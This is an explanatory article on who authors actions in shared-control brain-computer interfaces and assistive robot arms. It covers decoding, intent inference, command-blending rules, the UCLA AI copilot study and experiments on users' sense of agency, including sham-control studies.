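# Who authors the action in shared-control brain-computer interfaces and assistive robots

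## What does shared control mean, and what does it mean to be the author of an action?

In shared control, a movement depends on both a person's command and a machine's own. Engineers build it into many devices for people with paralysis, because the signals they can give are often too noisy or too coarse to steer a machine well without help. These signals may come from a joystick, a chin switch, or a brain-computer interface (BCI), which turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device.

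In an imagined case, a woman who cannot move her arms has an implant in the part of her brain that once moved them. She wants a drink, so she tries to reach for a cup on the table. A decoder, the algorithm that translates brain signals into commands, turns the attempt into a velocity for a robot arm. The arm drifts to the left. A second program, using a camera's view of the table, estimates that she is reaching for the cup, a step engineers call intent inference. It steers the arm towards the cup by mixing its command with hers, in proportions that vary between systems. The robot hand grasps the cup, but on the way the arm's elbow knocks a glass off the table and breaks it.

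Whether she broke the glass depends on what "she did it" means and on the device. Machines that share control with a patient come in three rather different kinds.

### The devices, and how far they have reached patients

BCIs for movement usually record from the motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles. They move a cursor, a robotic hand or, through electrical stimulation of the muscles, the person's own arm. The electrodes may pierce the cortex, lie on its surface or sit inside a vein. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, describes implants that are starting to move from short laboratory sessions to long-term use at home. The safety evidence comes from small groups of patients that sometimes overlap. One implant, NEO, is already on sale. It reads signals from the brain's outer lining and drives a robotic glove, and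 Chinese regulators approved it on 13 March 2026. According to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026), hospitals had tried it on 32 patients before that, and the first commercial recipient had surgery in July. The American company Neuralink announced in November that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has worked with more than 30 participants and that its implant remains investigational.

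An assistive robot arm, mounted on a wheelchair or a table, lifts, fetches or feeds for someone who cannot. Wheelchair-mounted arms controlled by a joystick have been on sale for years. Arms controlled through a brain implant are still in trials. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists an active study of computer and robot-arm control in people with quadriplegia, and shows its second recipient writing on a whiteboard with a marker held by the arm. Software has more room to intervene with an arm than with a cursor, which moves in only two dimensions, because using an arm involves coordinating joints, timing the grip and avoiding obstacles.

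Closed-loop stimulators act on the brain without commands from the patient. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, most often to ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. The closed-loop version, also called adaptive stimulation, records brain signals too and uses them to adjust the pulses. In 2013 the FDA approved a stimulator that responds to the onset of epileptic seizures, and in 2025 it approved adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The patient shares control in a looser sense, because she moves her own hand while the device alters the brain activity that moves it. Stimulators and brain-computer interfaces have also begun to merge. Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reported on a stroke patient who controlled a computer through the same implant that was stimulating his cortex to help him recover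 movement.

### Four things that "author" can mean

A person can cause an event, control it, feel that she did it, or be answerable for it. When someone with working arms reaches for a cup, all four are nearly always true of her, so nobody needs to tell them apart. When she uses a shared-control robot arm, some can be true without the others.

Causing is the weakest of these relations, and on its own it gives far too many authors. If the woman had not tried to reach, the arm would have stayed still and the glass would not have broken, so she is a cause of the breakage. So are the program that bent the arm's path, the engineer who decided how much clearance the elbow needs, and whoever left the glass there.

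Control also requires that the event depend on what she wants, so that it would have gone differently had she wanted something else. By that test, she controlled where the hand ended up but not the elbow, because her signal contained nothing about the elbow.

A device can move a person's body without that person controlling the movement. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with a man with tetraplegia whose implant detects his attempt to close his hand and then stimulates his forearm muscles to close it. Because the link between his brain and hand ran through their equipment, the researchers could control each step separately. In some trials they closed his hand when he had intended nothing, and in others they detected his intention but left the hand still. In the forced closures, his own muscles squeezed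 a ball and a tone followed, although he controlled neither the squeeze nor the tone.

Her sense of authorship may not match what caused the movement or who controlled it. She may experience the whole reach as hers, corrections included, or she may feel that she lost control of the arm. People can feel like the author of a choice that someone else steered. Magicians use techniques called forcing to lead a spectator to a particular card while leaving the impression of a free pick. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) reviews experiments in which spectators still felt they had chosen freely. If two cups stand on the table and the program picks one, she could similarly mistake its choice for her own.

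A user is answerable for an action when others may fairly ask her to explain it, apologize for it or pay for a broken glass. She can be answerable without controlling the action or feeling that she acted, just as a dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites someone. Theories of responsibility differ on how much control a person must have to be answerable.

The "it" in "she did it" can refer to several things. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* separates agency over an outcome, such as a light coming on, from agency over the bodily action that produced it, and adds agency over the decision to act. Toida gives an example close to the cup case, in which a person chooses an object and software corrects only the path of her virtual hand. Her agency over the decision may remain intact while her agency over the action weakens. The woman with the robot arm decided on the cup, shared control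 of the path, and never decided anything about the glass. If she is asked only whether she felt in control, her answer could be about the outcome, the action, or the decision.

### Feeling and judgement

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's action and, through it, its outcome. Psychologists distinguish the feeling of agency, which accompanies a movement without any reflection, from the judgement of agency, which is a person's explicit answer when asked whether she did something. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* describes the judgement as coming afterwards and drawing on beliefs, context and culture as well as the senses. While the arm moves towards the cup, the woman may simply feel that she is reaching. When her daughter asks who broke the glass, she will think about what she knows of the software, and she may well disown a movement that felt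 like hers a minute earlier.

Judgements are easy to collect by asking people. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) trained volunteers to work a robotic hand by imagining a movement of their own right hand while a cap of electrodes recorded their brain activity. The robotic finger pressed a key, a tone sounded, and the volunteers reported how much they had felt in control of the movement they had just seen. But such ratings are influenced by the person's beliefs, including beliefs about how the device works and what the experimenter hopes to hear.

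Researchers wanted to measure the feeling of agency without asking participants about it, and most settled on intentional binding, the tendency to perceive one's voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. In the original test, the participant watches a clock hand that goes round once in about two and a half seconds. In some blocks she presses a key whenever she likes and reports where the hand was when she pressed. In others she only hears a tone and reports when it sounded. When the key press then produces the tone, the press typically seems to come later than it did when it had no effect (action binding), and the tone seems to come earlier than it did by itself (outcome binding).

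A simpler version drops the clock. In the experiment by Caspar and colleagues the tone followed the keypress by 100, 500 or 900 milliseconds, and participants typed in their estimate of the gap. The score is a subtraction:

binding = average estimate after a voluntary press − average estimate after a passive press

In a passive press, something else moves the participant's finger, or she watches a press that she did not make. A negative difference means that she judged the gap to be shorter when she acted for herself. The subtraction is needed because people often misjudge short intervals for reasons unrelated to agency. In *The sense of agency in near and far space*, Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) criticize some studies for skipping it and reporting the raw error in the estimate as binding. They also object to the term "implicit sense of agency". Binding is an implicit measure because nobody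 asks the participant about agency, but it doesn't follow that it measures an implicit sense of agency.

### Does binding track intention at all?

Binding became popular because it seemed to depend on the intention to act. People perceived a key press and the tone that followed as closer together in time when they pressed the key voluntarily, but not when a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made the finger twitch.

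Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, tested this in virtual reality, which let them give people the same sights and touches with and without an action. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button go down by itself. Watching the hand shortened the estimated gap as much as pressing did. In a follow-up with the same two conditions, however, participants rated their agency higher when they had pressed the button themselves. The researchers concluded that binding reflects the perception that one event caused another, regardless of who acted.

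That result has not held up well. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, ran three versions of the experiment with 26 people in each, the last a close copy of the original. Each time, the gap seemed shorter to people who pressed than to people who watched a hand press (271 against 335 milliseconds, then 315 against 351, then 378 against 410). They had suspected that the original result came from people's tendency to drift towards middling guesses, but their own data did not support this. Their remaining explanation, a less precise hand tracker in the 2019 study, is tentative. The design also cannot show whether intending or moving shortens the gap, because people who press a button differ from people who watch in both respects.

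Comparing voluntary with passive movements tests the role of intention more directly, because the finger moves in both. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared a voluntary press, a press in which the experimenter pushed the participant's finger down, and an external event with no movement, and made all three about equally predictable. Voluntary and passive presses gave the same estimates, which were shorter than those for the external event. In the 2026 reanalysis of these data, the Bayes factor for a difference between voluntary and passive presses was 0.11 for effects that appeared nearby and 0.27 for effects further off. A Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference, and values below a third count as real evidence that there is none. A later virtual-reality study, *My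 avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, found more compression after passive movements than after active ones at delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds, the reverse of intentional binding.

Pooled results suggest that intention plays a role in binding. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 published studies, found a modest effect for action binding and a large one for outcome binding, and both were larger the more voluntary the action was. Outcome binding also varied with the delay, whether the outcome was heard or seen, and whether it was pleasant. A smaller meta-analysis by Marika Mariano and Laura Zapparoli covers 21 studies and more than a thousand people. According to the Bial Foundation's summary, *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action* (2025), binding was stronger when people chose their actions freely, and stronger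 for good outcomes than for bad ones, except in some morally charged or painful situations. Published studies probably overstate the effect somewhat, since failures to find binding are harder to publish, but this is unlikely to explain all of the dependence on volition.

The BCI experiment by Noel and colleagues bears on the dispute because it removed intention and left the movement. The man judged that his hand closed 526 milliseconds before it did when his own intention closed it, but only 355 milliseconds before when the researchers closed it for him. Intending the movement shifted its perceived time back towards the intention. The perceived time of the tone did not reliably change, though, and most studies of binding rely on that half of the effect. The experiment can't settle much, because it tested one man with an unusual history and a large general bias in his timing.

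The most defensible reading is that binding reflects a perceived causal link between two events, which acting voluntarily often strengthens. This is a particular problem for research on shared control, because the woman with the implant sees the arm move when she expects it to and the cup rise when the hand closes. A purely causal process would bind those events for her even if the software had controlled nearly all of the movement. A BCI study that reports binding but no ratings therefore provides little evidence about whether its participants felt that they authored the action.

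### Where the sense of agency comes from

Two explanations have dominated the field. The first is the comparator model, associated with the neuroscientist Chris Frith. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, which an internal model uses to predict what the movement will look and feel like. The brain then compares the prediction with the sensory feedback. A match makes the action feel like one's own, and a mismatch weakens that feeling. In one experiment that Toida describes, people stroked their own palm through a pair of linked robot arms. The touch felt more intense as the experimenters increased the mismatch in time or direction between the stroking hand and the stroked one, because the brain tones down touch that it can predict.

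The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed in 1999 that people infer their own authorship after the fact, much as they would infer anyone else's. On their account, a person concludes that she caused an event if she thought about it beforehand, the event fits the thought, and no other cause stands out. The inference does not require a motor signal. Their account explains how a spectator can feel that he chose a card the magician chose for him, which the comparator model does not obviously explain.

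The inference theory gives fairly clear answers for the cup case. She thought about the cup and the hand took it, so if the correction was smooth enough that she never noticed the software, she will feel that she did it. The broken glass matches no thought of hers, and once it breaks the software is an obvious alternative cause, so she should not feel that she broke it. The comparator model is harder to apply because it depends on what her brain was predicting. If it predicted the path she had in mind, the correction brought the arm closer to the prediction and should have strengthened her feeling of agency. If it predicted the consequences of each momentary command, drift included, then every correction was a small mismatch and should have weakened that feeling. She also has less feedback than usual to compare with the prediction, because she can see the robot arm but gets no sensation of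 it from her own muscles and joints. For this reason, Caspar and colleagues expected that acting through a BCI would reduce the sense of agency.

Most researchers no longer treat the two theories as mutually exclusive. According to the cue integration account, the brain combines the available evidence (its prediction, the feedback, how easy the action was to choose, and the result) into one estimate of who acted. Toida reviews studies that support this kind of mixture. People judge their agency to be stronger when an action is easier to select, whatever the outcome, and being told afterwards that they succeeded or failed changes their sense of agency over almost identical movements.

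That last finding matters for any machine meant to make its user succeed. If the elbow had missed the glass by a centimetre, the woman's signal and the software's correction could have been almost the same, but she would probably have felt more like the author of the reach.

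## How are the user's command and the machine's command combined?

Picking up the woman's cup involves decisions about whether the robot arm moves, which object it heads for, what path it takes and when it grips. Her brain signal can determine all of these or almost none of them, and engineers call the whole range "shared control". In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) sorted 195 robotics papers on the subject into 21 categories by method.

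Most BCI-driven devices with assistance follow the same steps as in the cup case: they decode the user's brain signals, infer her intent, combine her command with the machine's according to a rule, and move. The user then watches the arm and adjusts her next attempt. Every step shapes the movement, including decoding, which can seem to only pass along the user's command.

### The decoder's share

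In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp record a blurred sum of activity from many sources, weakened by the skull, so decoders tend to distinguish only a few mental states. Designers have to choose which command each state stands for. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2025 review, describes a small drone that people flew by imagining movements. Imagining moving the left or right hand steered it along one dimension, and imagining moving both hands or resting steered it along another, with both hands assigned to "up".

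A newer approach writes that assignment as text. In *Brain-Language-Action (BLA) Models* (2026), a language model receives an encoding of the user's EEG and written control mappings, and produces commands for a drone. The written instructions let a few distinguishable brain states cover more commands. The researchers fitted this proof of concept to an individual user, but it shows how much the meaning of a brain signal can depend on someone other than the user.

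Electrodes inside the cortex give a much richer signal than EEG. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *NI-ACT*, decoded which of seven directions a monkey's target lay in, with 90.6% accuracy on held-out trials. With EEG, Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, distinguished two imagined movements in 70% of test trials, where guessing would give 50%. The tasks and species differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they explain why EEG devices rely so heavily on assistance.

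For continuous control, many decoders include a Kalman filter, which predicts the next velocity from the last one and combines that prediction with the newest brain reading, giving more weight to whichever has been more reliable. What engineers call "the user's command" is therefore part measurement and part expectation about how people move. If the arm drifts left, the user may never have tried to go left. Software that removes the drift brings the arm closer to what the user wants, but software that removes a deliberate swerve takes it further away, and the drift and the swerve can look identical in the decoded command.

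### Estimating the goal

To tell them apart, the software needs an estimate of what she is reaching for. The standard tool is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | commands) ∝ P(commands | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal, given her commands, is proportional to how likely those commands would be if she had that goal, times how likely the goal was beforehand. Suppose there are two cups, A and B, and the software starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. She sends three commands. Each is of a kind that has probability 0.8 if the user wants A and 0.4 if the user wants B. Then:

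- cup A: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256
- cup B: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032

The probability that she wants cup A was 0.67 after one command and 0.80 after two. After the third, A is 8 times as likely as cup B, so its probability is 0.256 / 0.288, or 0.89. The software steers towards A. If she wanted B, it steers towards the wrong cup even though the arithmetic is correct. If the model is accurate, one in nine people who send these three commands wants B.

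The user can correct the machine's guess by steering. Suppose each command either fits goal A or doesn't, and one that doesn't has probability 0.2 if she wants A and 0.6 if she wants B. Two such commands reduce the odds of A over B from 8:1 to 8:9, which puts B narrowly ahead. By then, the arm has spent some time going the wrong way.

The calculation also treats her three commands as independent evidence. If the decoder drifts steadily towards A, they are closer to one error counted three times, and the correct probability is nearer 0.67 than 0.89. Random noise in the decoder can leave the assistant uncertain, which is fairly harmless, but a steady bias can make it assign a high probability to the wrong target.

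The probabilities usually come from a model of how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, assumed that people head for their goals fairly efficiently, so that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost (for example, its length) rises. Goals can then be compared by the detour each would imply. Suppose cup A stood 30 cm from where the hand started and cup B 50 cm. If the path so far plus the shortest way onward comes to 40 cm for A and 52 cm for B, the detour is 10 cm for A and only 2 cm for B. If the probability drops by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 10 cm of detour, B is 2.2 times as likely as A, even though the hand is now nearer to A. On recordings of eight people steering a robot arm, this kind of prediction was right about the intended object for much more of the time than picking the nearest one.

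Inferring the user's target from their steering fails when people don't steer the way the model expects. Some of the eight people moved one joint at a time, and others swung wide of obstacles. In one of the monkey recordings that Li and colleagues used, barriers and distractors made the hand's first movement point somewhere other than the target in 79% of trials. In that recording, signals from the premotor cortex, which is more involved in planning, identified the target better than signals from the primary motor cortex over the same time window (97.2% against 90.1%).

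A designer can sometimes just ask the user what she wants, but Javdani (2017) points out that many goals can't be reduced to a short list of options. Where to set a cup down, or how large a bite of food to cut, is a choice from a continuous range.

### The blending rule

Once the software has a goal, it can compute a command that leads there. The simplest way to combine this with the user's command is a weighted average, which Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, write in essentially this form:

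output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

The assistance level α runs from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the machine steers alone. The commands here are velocities, each with a direction and a speed.

If α = 0.5 and the two commands are arrows of equal length, their average points midway between them. If the woman wants the cup but her decoded command points 20° to the left of it, and the robot's command points at the cup, the arm moves at 10° to the left, so the assistance halves her error. If she instead wants a spoon that lies at 90° to the cup, and her command points straight at the spoon while the software has identified the cup as her goal, the arm moves at 45°, towards neither. The software computes the average in the same way whether this corrects her command or pulls the arm away from what she wants.

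The average also gets shorter as the arrows diverge. At 20° apart the arm keeps 98% of its speed, at 90° it keeps 71%, and if the two commands are directly opposed they cancel and the arm stops. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that some input will always get the arm moving again, unless the machine's command opposes every input in exactly the proportion that cancels it, or the machine has full control and stands still.

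Averaging two sensible plans can also produce a bad one. If the woman steers round the left side of the glass and the software steers round the right side, the blended path goes through the glass. One answer is to combine choices instead of motor commands. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (2021) describes an intelligent wheelchair that merges the driver's and the software's input when it selects the next nearby point to drive to. The designers objected that ordinary blending takes control from the driver at critical moments, so the chair responds poorly in cluttered rooms.

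Even the value of α doesn't say who controls what. By the formula, α = 1 is full autonomy. In the arm that Collier and colleagues built, α only changes the direction. The arm moves when the user pushes the joystick, at the speed the joystick sets, and stops when she lets go, whatever α is. Near the object she presses a button, and the hand goes forward about two inches and closes. A user of this arm at α = 1 has lost all say over the path and kept nearly all her say over whether and when it moves. (People in the study still felt less agency as α rose.)

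### Making the help depend on confidence

Most designers let α rise with the software's confidence in its guess. One measure of confidence that Dragan and Srinivasa used is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 when the hand is 30 cm from the cup and 0.75 when it is 10 cm away.

This can create a feedback loop. The hand may be 10 cm from the cup because the software pushed it there. Being closer raises the confidence, which raises α, which brings the hand closer still. Javdani addresses this by counting only the user's own inputs as evidence about the goal, so the arm's assisted movement can't confirm the guess that produced it. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because assistance also changes how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa found that users steered less precisely when the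 help was strong, which made their goals harder to predict.

In one experiment, eight students steered a robot arm to one of two objects by moving their own bodies in front of a tracking camera. In the "timid" mode, the robot's help grew with its confidence in its guess about the target, but levelled off before the robot took over. In the "aggressive" mode, the robot took charge once its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess added about 30 seconds. Aggressive help was beneficial overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

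In the two-cup example, that threshold would forbid a takeover after two commands, when the chance of error is 20%, and allow one after three, when it is 11%. The exact figure comes from eight people and one set of tasks, so it should not be applied to brain implants. But any designer of such a system has to choose a threshold, and that choice determines how often the machine pulls users towards the wrong cup.

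Users noticed when strong help went wrong. They pushed back against the robot, its confidence fell, and it returned control. When the help was right, some followed the robot's motion without realizing they were no longer steering. In the later *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), the same two researchers concluded that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

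### Acting before the goal is known

Confidence-based blending does little while the software is unsure, and for an EEG user that could be most of the reach. Hindsight optimization, the method that Javdani develops, offers help without choosing a goal first. For each possible movement, the software computes how costly it would be to make that movement now and then finish optimally for goal A, does the same for goal B and any others, and averages the costs, weighting each goal by its probability:

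chosen movement = the one with the smallest sum, over all goals, of P(goal) × cost of the movement if that is the goal

Suppose the hand is 30 cm from both cups, and the directions to them are at right angles. A 10 cm step towards A leaves 20 cm to A and about 32 cm to B, while a step straight ahead, between them, leaves 24 cm to each. If the cups are equally likely, the step towards A leaves an average of 26 cm, so the arm moves straight ahead, which brings it closer to both cups. After the three commands that bring the probability of A to 0.89, the step towards A leaves an expected 21 cm, so the arm turns towards A. Designers can add a penalty for departing from the user's command, which works as a kind of α.

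The name comes from the simplification that makes this computable, which is assuming that the goal will become known right after the current step. As a result, the arm never pauses or makes a small exploratory move just to find out what the user wants, as a helpful person might.

Javdani compared hindsight optimization with blending in a grasping study of ten people, and with blending, direct control and full autonomy in a feeding study of 23. In the grasping study, people grasped objects faster and with less input than they did with blending. But the arm could also pull back to a wrong spot despite the user's efforts. The software continuously treats the user's commands as evidence about her goal and decides how to act on that evidence, so her command influences the arm's movement but does not fully determine it.

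### The UCLA copilots

Designers can also train the assistance instead of writing it as a formula. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, published in 2025 by Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, is the best-known example for BCIs. Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. They wore EEG caps and attempted or imagined movements, which for the paralysed man were of the left leg, the right leg or both legs. A neural network classified the signals, and a Kalman filter turned its output into a velocity for a cursor or a robot arm.

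Such a decoder could be reading eye movements, since people look where they want to go. To guard against this, the researchers trained it with prompts in random places. The words "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight positions around the screen, and the cursor moved towards them only if the decoded action was a left-leg movement. The user's eyes therefore went to different positions while the correct signal stayed the same. Afterwards, the researchers could not reliably recover the target's position from the network's activity, so the decoder probably relied on attempted movement.

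The cursor task had eight targets in a ring, and the user had to hold the cursor on each for half a second. The copilot was a network trained by reinforcement learning, over 1.2 million steps of trial and error, to help move the cursor to its target. The paralysed man's target hit rate was 3.9 times as high with the copilot as without it. The group's 2024 preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, reported that the copilot made reaching targets up to 4.3 times as fast.

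In the second task, the robot arm had to pick up blocks and put them on crosses marked on a table. The arm's copilot found the blocks and crosses with a camera and an off-the-shelf vision model. With a single block, the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other participants improved from 10 to 25 successes out of 32, from 12 to 30 out of 32, and from 3 to 8 out of 16. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the engineering school's own account, the paralysed man moved a set of four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it.

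In the study, the user steered the robotic arm across the table in two dimensions. Software set its height, lowering it over roughly the last 20 cm, and the arm gripped or released without a command from him as soon as it came within 2.54 cm (one inch) of an available block or cross. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), wrote that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user", which is only partly right for the arm.

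This usually spared him trouble. But in four of his seven runs of the four-block task, the software used a stricter rule. It scored each block by its distance and the direction he was steering, and acted only on the block with the best score. Under this rule, the arm once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached. Someone watching the video would probably have attributed all three errors to him.

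The study provides little evidence about the people who most need a robot arm. Its one paralysed participant is paralysed in the legs, so he does not need a robot arm to pick things up. The researchers also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day, but did not continue with them because their EEG did not change clearly enough when they attempted leg movements. The researchers stress that those two might succeed with other movements. The results therefore cover only people whose signals a decoder could already read, and the tasks were far removed from everyday ones such as pouring a drink.

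### Handing over the whole movement

In the most automated designs, the user picks a goal and the machine does everything else. Earlier BCIs already launched a pre-programmed movement when they detected a particular mental state, and *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (2020) notes that users of one such system wanted more control even though it outperformed them. The range of possible movements is now wider because robots can run general policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into motion. A selection as coarse as "use the oven" can therefore be enough.

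Zhang and colleagues built such a system around a headset that tracks the eyes and overlays labels on the room. The user selects a mug by looking at it for three seconds, then imagines pushing with her left arm for "Place" or pulling with her right hand for "Use", and the robot works out the rest of the action. Eighteen healthy volunteers had the robot bring them a drink, put a spoon away in a drawer and put a plate of food in an oven. Only two of more than 140 robot movements failed, and the tasks, each two or three steps long, took about two minutes on average.

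The EEG decoder got 70% of test trials right. It could support near-perfect performance because the software waited for three identical readings in a row and then displayed the command for five seconds. If the command was wrong, the user could look away to reverse it, but she could not withdraw it. Looking away during those five seconds swapped "Use" for "Place", and the robot then carried out the swapped command.

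Li and colleagues used a single reading of the motor cortex, about a second long, to set the goal for an entire grasp. They fed monkey brain recordings from other laboratories to a simulated robot arm with three coloured cubes in front of it. The monkeys never saw or steered the arm. With the recorded signal, the arm went to the intended cube in all 30 test scenes and lifted it in 27. The brain signal alone determined which cube the arm went for. When the researchers swapped in a signal from a trial with a different target and changed nothing else, the new signal pointed at another cube in 16 cases, and the arm lifted that cube in 13 of them and nothing in the other three.

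The decoded goal also stayed fixed for the whole movement. When a continuous decoder gets a velocity wrong, the user sees the arm swerve and can steer it back. In this system the user could not correct a wrong goal during the movement, and a decoder that is right 90.6% of the time will produce a wrong goal about once in eleven attempts. The researchers left how a user might revise the goal to later work.

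Across these systems, the four decisions fall to different parties:

| System | Whether the arm moves | Where it goes | How it gets there | When it moves and grips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick blending with a fixed α | User | User, pulled towards the software's goal | Both, in proportion to α | User |
| α that rises with confidence | User at first, then software | User at first, then the software's guess | Software, once confident | Software, once confident |
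| Hindsight optimization | Both; the arm can move against the user | The software's running estimate from her commands | Software, adjusting to her commands | Both |
| UCLA arm copilot | User | User, among blocks the software allows | User across the table, software for height | User for speed, software for the grip |
| Gaze and EEG selection | User | User | Software | Software, after a five-second wait |
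| Single reading of the motor cortex | Nobody tested this with a user | Decoder, once | Software | Software |

The last row shows a harder problem. In that session, Li and colleagues took their reading from the half second before the signal that told the monkey to move, when the animal knew its target but had not started to reach. The simulated arm went to the right cube in 29 of 30 scenes and completed 20 grasps, more than it did with a reading taken after the signal. The earlier reading is attractive for speed. But a monkey that has learned to wait for a cue nearly always goes on to reach, while a person can plan a reach, remember that the coffee has gone cold, and stay still. If the woman's arm acted on a plan that she was about to drop, the software would have mistaken her preparation for a decision, even though it had the right cup and the right path.

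## When do users of brain-computer interfaces feel that they made the movement?

BCI users know what they were trying to do and can see what the device did, but they never see the decoder's output. This has let researchers secretly change how the decoder behaves while people use it to control a cursor or a hand, and ask whether those people still feel in control.

### A cursor that disobeys

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) tested 15 healthy people wearing EEG caps. In each trial, an arrow pointed left or right, the participant imagined clasping the hand on that side, and the decoder moved a cursor left or right. The participant then said whether they had felt in control of the cursor, yes or no. The researchers excluded anyone who could not learn to steer it, so the participants had some real control.

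For eight participants, the cursor lagged behind their brain activity by 0 to 3.75 seconds. In half of these trials it also moved in the opposite direction, so that imagining a left-hand movement sent it right. When the direction was not reversed, participants claimed control in 84% of trials with no delay and 58% with the longest delay. When it was reversed, they claimed control in 20% to 34% of trials, and the delay made no reliable difference.

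The other seven people had mostly shorter delays, and lags of up to a second did not affect their answers. With ordinary bodily movements, a lag of 150 to 300 milliseconds can weaken the sense of agency. EEG control is already slow and unreliable, so participants may not have noticed a little more delay.

The decoder read the imagined movements about equally well in every condition, so the participants were probably doing much the same thing mentally throughout. The share of the trial that the cursor spent moving in the direction of the arrow best predicted whether they said they had control. The point at which they were equally likely to claim or deny control was somewhere between 62% and 68%, and they mostly claimed it above that point and denied it below. The same curve fitted normal, delayed and reversed trials. Once the researchers had taken this share into account, the decoder's performance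 explained only 0.07% of the remaining variance in the answers.

This is why people claimed movements that their brain signals had not produced. Suppose the arrow points left and a participant imagines clasping her left hand, but the decoder misreads her for 80% of the trial. Normally the cursor would mostly go right, and she would deny having controlled it. If the researchers have reversed the cursor, the reversal cancels the decoder's error and the cursor mostly goes left. She will probably say that she controlled it, although the decoded signal mostly indicated right. She has no sensations from a moving limb to contradict the screen and cannot see the decoder's mistake, so she can only compare the direction she wanted with the direction she saw.

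The effect of the longest delay may have a similar explanation. The cursor took just over three seconds on average to reach the edge of the screen. With a lag of 3.75 seconds, it would have spent much of the trial following brain activity from before the participant started imagining, so it would have gone the wrong way more often.

Evans and colleagues concluded that people infer their agency afterwards from what they see, and that the brain's own predictions matter little for this kind of action. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Decoder performance measures how well a simple classifier decoded a few EEG rhythms, and the brain may make predictions that the classifier misses. The participants also knew which way the cursor should go before it moved, so a comparator that checks the result against a goal rather than a muscle command would produce the same answers.

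### Control that was never there

If people judge by what they see, a device that doesn't use brain signals should also give them a sense of agency. Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, put EEG caps on 36 volunteers and projected a virtual hand onto the table between their own two hands. They told the volunteers that a computer would detect when they imagined the extra hand closing and then close it. But they had not connected the EEG, and the hand closed at random on 80% of the cues. Most volunteers agreed that they had controlled it, typically choosing the second-strongest of seven possible answers, while seven were neutral or disagreed.

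The illusion depended on what the volunteers believed. Eight of them came back for a session in which they imagined the same movement and watched the hand close, but knew that they had no control over it. None reported feeling any control. Their intention still matched the result, so a match does not seem to be enough. The person must also believe that her intention could have reached the device. This fits Wegner and Wheatley's theory that people see themselves as the cause of an event when no other cause stands out. But people who know that the equipment is off have little reason to tick "I controlled it", whatever they felt, so the volunteers' beliefs may have changed their answers more than their experience.

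*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) compared faked and real control in the same 30 healthy volunteers, who were trained to close a virtual hand by imagining squeezing their own. In a third of the trials, the decoder triggered the hand. In the rest, the hand closed 3 to 5.5 seconds after a cue, regardless of the volunteer's brain activity. On a scale from 1 to 9, the volunteers rated their agency at 5.75 for the faked movements and 5.57 for the real ones, which is not a reliable difference. When the researchers revealed the trick at the end, every volunteer said they had been unaware of it.

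The deception worked because real EEG control is slow. Volunteers who are used to trying for several seconds before anything happens can't tell a late response from an unrelated event. Still, 17 of the 30 gave reliably lower ratings when the wait was longer.

People do not always readily accept faked control. In *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand*, agency ratings during feedback averaged 1.59 when a robotic hand followed the participants' brain activity, 0.78 when the feedback was a sham and −0.35 when it contradicted them. With only 21 participants, the difference between real and sham feedback fell just short of statistical significance, so participants may still have noticed a difference.

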